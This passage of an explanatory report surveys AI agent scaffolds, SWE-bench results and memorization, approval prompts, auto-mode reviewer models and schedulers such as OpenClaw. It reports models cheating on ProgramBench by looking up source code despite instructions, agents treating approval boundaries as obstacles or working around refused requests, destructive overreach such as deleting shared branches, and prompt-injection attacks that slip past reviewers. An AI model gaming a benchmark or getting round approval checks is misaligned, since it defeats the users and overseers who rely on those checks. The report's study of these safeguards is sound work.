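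The scaffold then reads the page again and makes a new list, because typing may have brought up search suggestions and changed the numbers. The model could next choose the "Google Search" button. It would then get a list of links from the results page, and the cycle would repeat until the model reported that the task was done.

A person does all of this in a few seconds. The agent needs a model call and a fresh description of the page for each step or small group of actions. According to Zunic's *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, each description, including its screenshot, takes up 50 kilobytes or more, so twenty steps produce about a megabyte. With so much old material in the prompt, models lost track of the task and tried to use elements that were no longer on the page. The company's solution, similar to SWE-agent's, was to keep the last few descriptions (three in Zunic's example)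 and delete the older ones.

### What later models made unnecessary

Browser-use has since dropped most of this design. In version 1.0, released on 10 November 2026, the model no longer picks from a set of actions. According to Browser Use's current documentation, the model writes a piece of Python at each step, and the scaffold runs it against the browser and returns the output to the model. The code can use the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the set of low-level commands that Chrome offers to other programs. For the cat search, one piece of code could open the results page directly and print the titles.

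The company had already made the same change to its command-line tool in July. Browser Use (2026) explained that agents could now inspect a page and recover from errors as they had learned to do when coding. Agents can still click numbered elements, but this is now one convenience among several. The example in Zunic (2026), in *browser-use 1.0.8*, appears to include a click on element 41.

Zunic justifies the change by arguing that models trained by reinforcement learning on coding and browsing can already use a browser, so every planning module or special click command only restricts them to what a developer thought of in advance. He writes that an agent is "just a for-loop of messages" and that 99% of the work happens in the model. That percentage is rhetoric, not a measurement, but Zunic had built and discarded the kind of framework he is criticising.

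Zunic, in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, describes how the company replaced thousands of lines of code for finding and clicking elements with a scaffold of about 600 lines that the agent could edit. The developers had forgotten to include a function for uploading files. An agent that needed one partway through a task wrote it, and the developers found out only when they looked at the code changes. When a 12-megabyte file then exceeded the connection's limit of about 10 megabytes, the agent switched to sending it in pieces.

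The company held the opposite view in 2025. Sweeting listed ten ways a Chrome tab can crash, and the developers wrote separate monitoring programs to catch such failures so that the agent wouldn't have to deal with them. Zunic now says this was a mistake, because a current model can read the error message, reconnect and try again.

The company's own test supports a weaker version of the argument, since removing the extra layers apparently saved tokens but didn't make the agent noticeably better at the tasks. Browser Use compared its small scaffold with three other browser tools on 100 tasks, using the same agent, model, cloud browser and judge. None of the four had a clearly higher success rate, but the small scaffold used a median of 2.1 million input tokens per task, against 3.3 to 6.7 million for the others.

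A competing project, Stagehand, has gone further and removed its agent loop. Stagehand argues that showing a model the page at every step made sense when nobody could trust a model with a browser, but that many steps, such as clicking a familiar button, don't need a model. It recommends having a coding assistant write a script once and running that script each time, which also avoids the repeated cost that Xiao noticed in AutoGPT. Before version 1.0, browser-use similarly let users save a successful run and replay it with new details, but Browser Use warned that the replay would stop if the page had changed.

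Zunic's list of the parts that survived this pruning includes retrying failed connections, staying within providers' rate limits, counting tokens, shortening the history and giving the agent an explicit way to finish. Codex stops when the model replies without a tool request, but Zunic found that agents working this way often stopped too early. In the company's autonomous mode, the run ends only when the model calls a tool named "done". Stopping early matters more in an unattended run because nobody is there to tell the agent to continue.

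Isolation has become more important as agents have gained more freedom. A scaffold with a fixed list of actions can check each one, but a program written by the model can do the same thing in many ways. Browser-use, for example, lets a user restrict an agent to certain websites. In most set-ups the browser refuses to open other sites, but the agent's Python code can still contact them by other routes. That code can also read passwords the user has asked the scaffold to hide. Zunic calls the website restriction "a guard for an aligned model, not a sandbox" and recommends running untrusted tasks in a container or virtual machine.

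Users have to arrange that protection themselves. The AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* entry, which covers the product before version 1.0, gives it the highest autonomy level, L5. The entry found no actions that required the user's approval and noted that the documentation seemed to recommend but not require a sandbox. Users could still pause or stop the agent at any time. The company now discusses human approval for sensitive steps, among other features, with business customers.

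Tools that give agents access to websites also remain useful, because sites can still block automated visitors however well the model reasons. Browser Use hosts browsers designed to avoid detection and solve CAPTCHAs. In the company's test on 100 sites that block bots, these browsers got through on 90.5% of visits, compared with 3% for ordinary automated Chrome. The company chose sites where its browsers had previously done well and ordinary Chrome had not, so the gap across the whole web is probably much smaller.

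Browser Use also sells this access, along with hosted agents and its own models, and has raised $17 million. The library is still free, and users can run it with a browser and a model on their own computer, but version 1.0 uses the company's paid model and browser by default. The browser automation in Manus, a commercial agent, was built on the library, and OpenClaw agents can use the company's browsers.

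Browser-use had 118,097 GitHub stars in October 2026, more than twice as many as its competitors Stagehand and Skyvern combined. The company counted 1.6 million agent runs on its paid service in the 30 days to 16 October, which is a better measure of use than stars but leaves out people who run the free library on their own machines. About 95% of those runs finished and returned a result. Customers had a model judge 13,807 of the runs, and it marked 64% of them as successful. Customers chose which runs to judge and could set their own criteria, so the success rate for all runs could be quite different.

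## A working agent in about a hundred lines of code

Nearly every agent loop since 2023 follows a pattern called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described it in October 2022, nearly two months before ChatGPT came out. Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. A model that only reasons in text can't look anything up, so one invented fact can make all its later reasoning wrong, while a model that only acts tends to lose track of where it is in the task. In one of the paper's examples, from a text game set in a house, an agent without written reasoning looks for a pepper shaker in a sink that doesn't contain one, then keeps trying actions that can't work.

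In ReAct, the model writes a thought, then an action, and the environment returns an observation. Before each action, the agent's context is everything it has observed and done so far, c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_t), and the agent picks its next action from a set A. ReAct enlarges A to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. A thought, which is an action from L, changes nothing outside the model and produces no observation, but it becomes part of the context, so later actions can depend on it.

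Yao and colleagues first tried this without training a model. They gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, a few worked examples written by people. On 134 household games, the model succeeded 71% of the time with the best set of examples and 45% with the best set that left out the thoughts. On a simulated shopping site, it succeeded 40% of the time with thoughts and 30% without them, while human experts reached about 60%. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone. There, the model often failed by repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, as AutoGPT would do in overnight runs a few months later.

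*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the success of ReAct prompting depended mainly on how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. It also found that alternating thoughts with actions was not the source of the gains, so *ReAct* may have credited the wrong cause.

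In another 2022 experiment, which has held up better, Yao and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful runs on the Wikipedia questions. When these models had only examples in the prompt, ReAct was the worst of four methods. After training it was the best, and a model with 8 billion parameters beat one nearly eight times its size without this training, whichever method the larger model used.

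### The loop taken apart

Mini-SWE-agent is a ReAct loop with almost everything else removed. Some of the researchers behind SWE-agent released it in July 2025, after asking whether an agent a hundred times simpler could work nearly as well. Lieret and Jimenez (2026), in *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, explain that as models improved, much of SWE-agent's special interface became unnecessary. The main part of the new agent is about 100 lines of Python. The version that SWE-bench (2025), the same group's benchmark site, published alongside its GPT-5 results works like this:

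```
history = [general instructions, task]
repeat:
    if steps >= 250 or cost >= $3:
        stop without an answer
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    commands = marked commands found in reply
    if there is not exactly one command:
        add "give exactly one command" to history
        start the next step
    output = run the command in a new shell
    if it takes longer than 60 seconds:
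        end it and add a warning to history
        start the next step
    if the first line of output is the finishing phrase:
        stop and submit the remaining lines
    add output to history
```

The only tool is Bash, the standard Linux command shell. The model searches, reads and edits files with the same commands a programmer would type. The first version looked for a marked command in the model's text instead of using the tool-request format that model providers offer. Version 2 uses tool requests, and according to SWE-bench, results from the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

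SWE-agent shortened all but the last five results in its history, whereas mini-SWE-agent keeps every result and cuts the middle only from those longer than 10,000 characters. The record of a run is therefore exactly what the model received, which makes mistakes easy to trace. Because the record is ordinary text, one model can also continue another's work. Lieret and Jimenez report that switching randomly between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 during a run improved performance. However, the loop cannot shorten a history that outgrows the context window.

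Each command runs in its own process, which ends when the command does. If the model changes folder in one step, the next step starts back in the original folder, so the model has to put the folder change and the command that depends on it on one line. But this design also lets developers move the agent into a container by replacing a single function call. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, the developers' tutorial by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, suggests that the design may even help models, because they have less hidden state to track.

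A run ends when the model prints a fixed phrase or the run reaches its limit on steps or money. Badly formatted replies and slow commands don't end it, because the scaffold adds an error message to the history and calls the model again. The loop has no approval prompt and runs whatever command it finds in the model's reply. On the benchmark, commands run inside a container.

### One bug, step by step

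One of the benchmark's real bugs comes from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Django checks that usernames contain only letters, digits and a few symbols, but it accepted names ending in a line break. Its pattern ended in "$", which in Python also matches just before a final line break.

In a typical run, the model might begin by writing a thought that it first needs to find the code, then give the command "grep -rn UsernameValidator django/". The scaffold runs the search and adds the matching lines to the history, including one from validators.py. In the second step, the model prints that file with "cat", and the output contains two validators with the same faulty pattern.

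In the third step, the model runs a "sed" command that replaces "$" with "\Z", which matches only at the very end of the text. Sed prints nothing when it works, so the model receives an empty result and exit code 0, which means success. In the fourth step, the model writes and runs a few lines of Python to check that Django now rejects a name ending in a line break.

To finish, the model runs one command that prints the finishing phrase and then a list of every change to the code. The scaffold detects the phrase and submits the list.

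*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) reproduces the log of a run on a different kind of task. The task was to test the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers, and to find the starting number up to a million with the longest sequence. The scaffold contains nothing specific to mathematics or to fixing bugs. The model listed the files in the folder, searched them for existing Collatz code and found none. It then wrote and ran a script that checked all million numbers in 1.1 seconds and found the answer, 837,799. Its fourth command submitted the work.

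### The same loop with different models

The Django bug comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company created the set with the original SWE-bench team in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and 500 remained. Of those, 231 come from Django, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026).

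The model receives a written report of a problem and the project's code from before the fix. Its answer counts only if it passes two groups of tests that the model can't see. The first group failed before the fix, and the second already passed and is included to catch repairs that break something else.

Because mini-SWE-agent does so little to help a model, SWE-bench uses it to compare models under the same conditions. The leaderboard is therefore a natural experiment in which the model changes while the loop stays almost fixed. SWE-bench reported a score of 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 in July 2025. Gemini 3 Pro raised this to 74% later that year, and Claude Opus 4.5 led with 76.8% in February 2026.

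Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) covers many more models with the same scaffold. It also divides the problems by how long they would take a person. This is a selection of its results:

| Model | All 500 problems | Under 15 minutes (194) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 7.8% | 14% | 5% | 0% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 33.6% | 46% | 28% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% |
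| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

Vals AI retired the test in September 2026 because so many models scored near the top. The loop solved about one problem in thirteen with the weakest model and nearly all with the strongest. Longer runs don't explain the difference, because GPT OSS 120B used about as many tokens per problem as Claude Opus 5 but solved roughly a third as many problems.

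Models from 2024 are mostly missing from the table. The closest figure comes from Vals AI's *SWE-bench*, an earlier test with the fuller SWE-agent scaffold, where GPT-4o solved 27.2% of the tasks. If SWE-agent's special commands made any difference, they should have helped GPT-4o, so the scaffold is unlikely to explain why newer models score higher in a plainer loop.

Size doesn't explain all the differences in score either. Qwen 3.6 27B and Qwen 3.8 27B both have 27 billion parameters, but the first solved 70% of the problems and the second 86%. The improvement probably came from training, but the experiment can't show which part of the training mattered, since developers change many things between versions.

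### How much of the score is memory

Some of the improvement comes from models having seen the answers. The problems and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce details of certain problems or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern and the exact line numbers when given only the reference number of the username bug.

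OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. It judged 82 of them (59.4%) to be so badly specified or tested that even an excellent programmer would find them extremely difficult or impossible. Some tests require a function name that isn't in the problem report, so they reject correct fixes that use another name.

These 82 problems are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hasn't already seen the missing details should struggle to score much above 84%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 problems in total, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. A strong model might guess some of the details from a project's conventions, but 67 is a lot to guess correctly, and memorization is the likelier explanation for most of them.

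The highest scores therefore overstate how well these agents would do on unfamiliar bugs. But memorization alone probably can't explain the rise in scores since 2024, because models also differ widely on newer tests that use the same loop. The gap is clearest on DeepSWE, a harder set of software problems, where *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports scores of 70% for GPT-5.5 and 5% for Gemini 3 Flash. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models were less than eight points apart.

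### What the hundred lines leave out

The 100 lines cover only the loop and its error handling. Lieret and Jimenez say that contacting the model, running commands and starting the program take "a bit more", and Willison puts the whole program at about 9,000 lines. Much of the rest is probably there for convenience, since the package also supports several kinds of container, runs benchmarks in bulk and displays old runs. The developers' tutorial builds a working agent in about 60 lines by leaving out the spending limit and most of the error handling, so the figure of 100 fairly describes how much code somebody has to write.

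The agent needs more than its own hundred or so lines of code. The tutorial's program uses LiteLLM, a library that connects to more than a hundred model providers, though a few lines would be enough to connect to a single one. Bash and its companion programs do the searching and editing that SWE-agent handled with its own commands. The operating system starts each command and ends it if it takes too long. Programmers spent decades building these parts, but nearly every Linux computer already has them, and anyone can download them for free.

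The instructions are also longer than the loop. The benchmark's prompt recommends a workflow of finding the relevant files, reproducing the problem, fixing it, checking the fix and testing unusual cases. It also includes examples of how to create and edit files and a warning against running programs that wait for typed input. A person has thus supplied the outline of a plan that suits almost any bug, whereas BabyAGI's model had to generate its own list of tasks.

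The largest omission is the model's training. Lieret and Jimenez recommend mini-SWE-agent to people who want to train models, because a model trained in such a plain loop won't come to depend on one scaffold's features. Developers have probably trained recent models in similar loops. If so, a shell is no longer an awkward environment for them, as it was for GPT-4 Turbo. The 2022 result with 3,000 successful runs was an early, small example of this kind of training.

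But the shortest loop isn't always the best. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models consistently did better in Codex than in a scaffold that offered only a terminal.

### Short tasks with an answer key

Fixing a reported bug is also an unusually convenient job for an agent, because someone has already found and described the problem and the code to change already exists. By Vals AI's count, 455 of the 500 problems would take a person an hour or less, and only three would take more than four hours. Successful runs are short too. SWE-bench found that most models finish them well before the fiftieth step, that GPT-5 gained little after the thirtieth, and that agents take longer to fail than to succeed.

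Tests make the work easy to check and therefore well suited to reinforcement learning. Many of the jobs people give to unattended agents, such as sorting an inbox or researching a market, have no such tests.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* also uses mini-SWE-agent as the scaffold, but its tasks are closer to an experienced engineer's work. Its 100 tasks, half of them private, include building features from realistic instructions and investigating faults that appear only when a program runs. Claude Opus 5.5 led with a basic success rate of 61.8%. It scored 39.3% on the stricter "tasteful" solve rate, which seems to reflect whether the code suits the project. GPT-6 Astra was close behind on both measures and used fewer than half as many steps.

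*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave models a finished program and its documentation, without the source code, and had them write a new program that behaves identically. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the video processor FFmpeg and the PHP programming language. The models could run the original program as often as they liked, but they never saw the tests. A typical task has 770 tests.

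None of the nine models in the May 2026 paper fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The same model in the same scaffold had solved 82% of SWE-bench Verified. The models tended to put the whole program in one file, which human programmers rarely do with large projects. SuanNi reports in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* that a later model, GPT-5.5, achieved the first perfect score on a task.

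The researchers cut off internet access after finding that a shell gives a model easy ways to cheat. In a trial with access, they told the models in the prompt not to cheat, but a panel of nine AI judges still flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the tasks for the three stronger models. In most of those runs, the model had looked up the original source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are approximate.

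The limits on the runs don't explain the low scores. Yang and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps and six hours per task, but Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls and GPT-5.4 averaged 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 475 calls and still did slightly worse than Opus. This simple scaffold accepts the finishing phrase whether or not the program works, so nothing in it makes a model continue when its work is unfinished.

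## Approval prompts and the settings that switch them off

Mini-SWE-agent runs whatever command it finds in the model's reply. The coding agents that most people install on their own computers have one more condition in the loop, between the reply and the command:

```
reply  = model(history)
action = tool request found in reply
if settings require approval for action:
    show action to the user and wait
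    if the user refuses:
        add the refusal to history
        start the next step
result = run(action)
add result to history
```

Deleting the block that starts at the first "if" leaves a working agent that never prompts for approval. Most scaffolds have a setting that makes the condition false, which has the same effect without a code change. AutoGPT's continuous mode was an early example.

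According to Anthropic, before Claude Code takes an action, it checks for a rule that forbids the action, then applies the current permission mode, then checks for a rule that allows the action. It prompts the user only if none of these steps has determined whether the action is allowed.

### What the person sees

Approval prompts often give the user little information to base a decision on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval and reports that the prompt in most commercial products shows the raw command on a single line. Some products show only a question like "Allow this action?" by default. File edits are easier to judge because agents can show what would change in the text.

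The text of a command may not reveal its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that script. The user would have to read the script to make an informed choice. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and 31 of them involved prompts that gave the user too little information.

An approval prompt can be more informative when the possible actions are known in advance. Microsoft gives an example from an agent that looks after cloud services. The prompt identifies a slow service, lists high memory usage as the cause, and proposes a restart. It also includes a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The user then clicks "Approve" or "Deny". A scaffold can't easily predict the effects of an arbitrary shell command in this way.

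### From asking every time to never asking

Coding agents offer several settings between constant prompts and none. The table compares Claude Code and Codex with Google's Antigravity CLI, which runs in a terminal, and Cline, an open-source agent:

| What runs without a prompt | Claude Code | Codex | Antigravity CLI | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little except reading | Manual | read-only sandbox, "on-request" approval | strict | Auto Approve off |
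| Actions on an approved list | allow rules | "untrusted" approval | request-review, with pre-approved actions | Auto Approve |
| File edits in the project | acceptEdits | workspace-write sandbox, "on-request" approval | no separate mode | Auto Approve |
| Nearly everything | bypassPermissions | full access, "never" approval | always-proceed | YOLO mode |

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes three more modes for Claude Code. In plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a plan but normally can't edit anything until the user approves the plan. In dontAsk mode, the scaffold refuses every action that would otherwise trigger an approval prompt. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions on every Claude plan, a second model reviews actions.

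Claude Code's "--dangerously-skip-permissions" flag switches off its approval prompts. Anthropic tells users to run this mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access. It warns that the mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions". Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Before using the mode for the first time, the user must accept responsibility for what the agent does.

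Even then, rules that forbid an action still apply, and the scaffold still prompts the user for approval before running a command it identifies as deleting, for example, the user's entire home folder. If nobody answers within two minutes, the scaffold refuses the command and the agent carries on. The time limit is meant for unattended sessions. Users can switch off this prompt too, with a separate setting that Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines whose contents they are willing to lose.

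Codex's "never" approval policy works with every sandbox mode, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A user can therefore let Codex edit a project all night without asking for approval, while the operating system stops its commands from writing outside the project or reaching the network. The flag "--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox", or "--yolo" for short, turns off both the approval prompts and the sandbox, and OpenAI marks it "not recommended".

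OpenAI suggests that people who need full access run Codex in a container, and it provides an example with a firewall. It warns that a malicious project could still send out anything stored in the container, including the user's Codex login details, so it advises using this set-up only with trusted code.

Google stopped serving individual users through an older agent, Gemini CLI, in June 2026 and then moved them to Antigravity. According to Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, the default mode pauses before any command or file change that the user hasn't already approved. The "proceed-in-sandbox" mode runs commands without asking, but in a container where they can't change the user's own files. In "always-proceed" mode the agent works directly on the user's machine and never asks. Google introduces its own "--dangerously-skip-permissions" flag under the heading "Living dangerously".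 It recommends the flag for local work under the user's control and tells users to "still be prepared for surprises".

Cline's *YOLO Mode* warns more bluntly that under YOLO mode "every safety guardrail is removed", including those for destructive terminal commands and forms submitted on websites. The user turns it on by ticking a box in the settings, with no further warning. Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode* describes a more selective alternative that lets users choose which actions can go ahead without a prompt and keep the prompts for riskier ones.

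Docker's *YOLO Mode* traces the term "YOLO mode" to the code editor Cursor and lists similar switches in most coding agents by 2026. The option to skip approval is therefore an ordinary product feature, and its name usually includes a warning.

### Headless mode

An approval prompt needs someone to answer it, but headless mode opens no interactive session. A script or server starts the agent with a written request and collects the reply. Claude Code and Antigravity run this way with the option "-p", and Codex with the command "codex exec".

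Programmers ordinarily use it in automated software testing. Many teams practice continuous integration, in which a server runs a project's tests each time a programmer submits a change. The same server can run an agent. If a test fails, for example, a script might send the agent the error log, ask it to find the cause, and post the answer beside the change.

Nobody is there to answer approval prompts in an unattended run, so the scaffold needs a fixed rule for whether to refuse or allow actions that would normally require approval. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code refuse them by default in headless runs, so a team has to list the permitted actions beforehand or choose another mode. OpenAI's suggested setting for test servers combines the read-only sandbox with the "never" policy. This prevents the agent from changing files, which it doesn't need to do if it only has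 to explain a failure.

A headless run can therefore be both unattended and tightly restricted. Cline's developers took the opposite approach with YOLO mode, which they built mainly for a version of Cline that scripts can run.

### How people answer the prompts

Users approve nearly all the requests they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the share at 93% in March, without giving a sample size. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an account of Anthropic's later data, put it at 97% by August. But when Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

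A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of an agent's actions are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they think it is dangerous. Still, the contrast suggests that people have more to say about a plan than about a single command.

Many users switch off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

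Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy suggests that people switch off approval prompts more often as they gain experience. Its approval figures come from interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise may come from people learning to set it up as they had wanted all along. Most turns were also too short to leave running overnight, with a median of about 45 seconds, according to a summary of the study by jc-aiwiki.

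Anthropic ran a controlled experiment to find out whether people catch dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, "a single permission prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command", according to Anthropic's description, quoted by Willison. The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode's reviewing model stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

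A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, adds that approving the command did not run anything dangerous, because only the text of the prompt had changed. It also reports that the model blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people blocked six that the model had let through.

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after more than 50 prompts, while the model's rate stayed level. That decline is good evidence that repetition wears down attention. The low starting figure is harder to interpret because paid testers on a borrowed machine have less to lose than people working with their own files.

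Smaller studies by others had similar findings. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people about their habits before testing a new kind of prompt. Only three read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to keep working, which would make it a poor guide to what people want to permit. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

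### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic calls auto mode's second model a classifier. The user types a request, and the agent works on it without stopping. Reading files and editing within the project usually need no review, while shell commands and web requests generally go to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the user sees a notification and the agent receives the reason, so the agent can try something safer. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for the agent to retry.

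In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent finds matching branches on the shared server and prepares to delete them. The classifier would block the deletion because it is permanent, the request is vague, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The classifier also applies limits that the user states in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", it blocks uploads to the shared repository. But it takes these limits from the conversation each time it makes a decision, so a limit can be lost when the scaffold shortens the history. In much the same way, Yue's OpenClaw agent lost its instruction to ask. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

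Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates from three tests of the version released in March:

| Test | Actions | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 0.4% |
| Real cases where an agent had overstepped | 52 | Allowed a dangerous action | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | Allowed a dangerous action | 5.7% |

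The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use, but it comes from only nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to, whereas a user at the screen would know what they had meant.

Other products now use the same method. In Codex, a separate reviewer agent can answer requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as a request to use the network. OpenAI says the screen shows a status such as "Approved" or "Denied", and sometimes a risk level. Actions inside the sandbox get no extra review. If a review fails or takes too long, the action under review doesn't run. OpenAI says it keeps the reviewer separate from the agent doing the work because training an agent to complete tasks pushes it to treat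 an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

Cursor and Devin have similar reviewers. In Devin, the model judges only what the user's own rules don't decide. LangChain's coding agent offers a reviewer too, but LangChain's *Approval modes* warns that the reviewer is "not sandbox containment" and can't guarantee that an action is safe.

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports how some of these reviewers performed when outside testers attacked them. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, found that the improved Claude Code classifier missed 7% of attacks it hadn't met before. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections. None succeeded against Claude Code's auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against Codex with its reviewer and 19% against Codex with full access. The Claude and Codex results also depend on the underlying models, so the gap between the two products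 doesn't measure the reviewers alone.

### Whether to skip the prompts

Supporters of fewer prompts argue that a prompt people approve by habit gives little protection. Prompts also slow the work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, points out that one person can't approve every command when sessions last for hours or several run at once. A container limits what a bad command can reach no matter how tired the user is. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when sandboxed commands could run automatically.

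Data from real use seem to support this. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged and had a model rate any harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 or above includes deleting records from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action rated 7 or above that the user hadn't clearly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, so the comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

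Isolating an agent in a container can't undo what it does on a live website. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. Some people skip both approval prompts and isolation. Of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that users had set to run automatically. These figures don't give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many similar runs went well.

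Careful review can still be useful, even though the average user is careless. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action, and advises against using it in place of careful human review of critical systems. Users may also find it hard to know what the model is checking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated prompts and automated review they can't inspect.

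Better prompts might remove part of that choice. The ordinary "Always Allow" option allowed every use of a tool, but the prototype in *Options, Not Clicks* let users limit it, for example to one folder or one company's email addresses. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes showing whether an action can be undone and asking for further confirmation if it can't.

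The evidence against asking users to approve every command is strong, though most of it comes from Anthropic, which benefits when its agents can work longer. But it doesn't support removing the prompts from an agent that has full access to someone's computer and accounts. Microsoft recommends approval for incidents on live systems and autonomous operation for routine health checks and test systems. It advises new users to start with approval, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and make only the tasks where they consistently agree with it autonomous.

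## Schedulers and always-on agents

An agent with its approval prompts switched off can keep working once it has started. But an agent that isn't running can't detect a new email or check the time, so if nobody types a request, a timer or an event has to start it.

Cron, the Unix scheduler, has done this for ordinary programs since the 1970s. It keeps a list of times and commands and runs each command when its time comes. With headless mode, a single line in that list is enough to run Codex at seven o'clock every weekday morning:

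```
0 7 * * 1-5  cd ~/shop && codex exec "List yesterday's changes and flag risky ones"
```

The five fields at the start stand for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, and an asterisk means "any". Cron runs the agent like any other scheduled job, such as a nightly backup. It doesn't check whether a run has got stuck, so OpenClaw's *How automations work* advises adding a time limit when starting its agent this way. The suggested command sends the agent a request to stop after ten minutes and forces it to stop a minute later if it is still running.

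An event trigger starts a run when something happens, rather than at a set time. A test server that starts an agent after each code change works this way. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* describes a web address on the user's machine that accepts short requests from other programs if they include a secret token. One sample request contains the text "New email received" and a setting that wakes the agent immediately. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* also describes triggers that fire when a long command finishes or when new lines, such as those containing "ERROR", appear in a log file. The matching lines become part of the model's prompt.

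Event triggers can give outsiders some influence over the agent. If new email starts a run, anyone who knows the address can start one and send text to the model, which makes prompt injection possible. That is probably why OpenClaw's *Automations* recommends a restricted reader for Gmail.

### What keeps OpenClaw running

The programmer Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw as Clawdbot in November 2025 and renamed it in January 2026. Its agent loop is much like Codex's, and its main addition is the Gateway, a program that stays on between runs. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw*, the Gateway runs as a background service on Linux or macOS. It passes messages to the right conversation and checks who sent them.

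The Gateway connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Discord, so a voice note on WhatsApp and a text on Slack reach the same agent. The agent can also use these services to contact its owner when no window is open on the computer. Users can swap the underlying model, choosing Claude, Gemini or a model on their own machine.

OpenClaw's memory is stored text. The scaffold saves conversations and normally adds a set of files from the agent's folder to the prompt. Each scheduled job can also have a short note, called scratch, which the agent can read and rewrite during that job. OpenClaw warns users not to keep passwords there, because the scaffold sends the note to the model.

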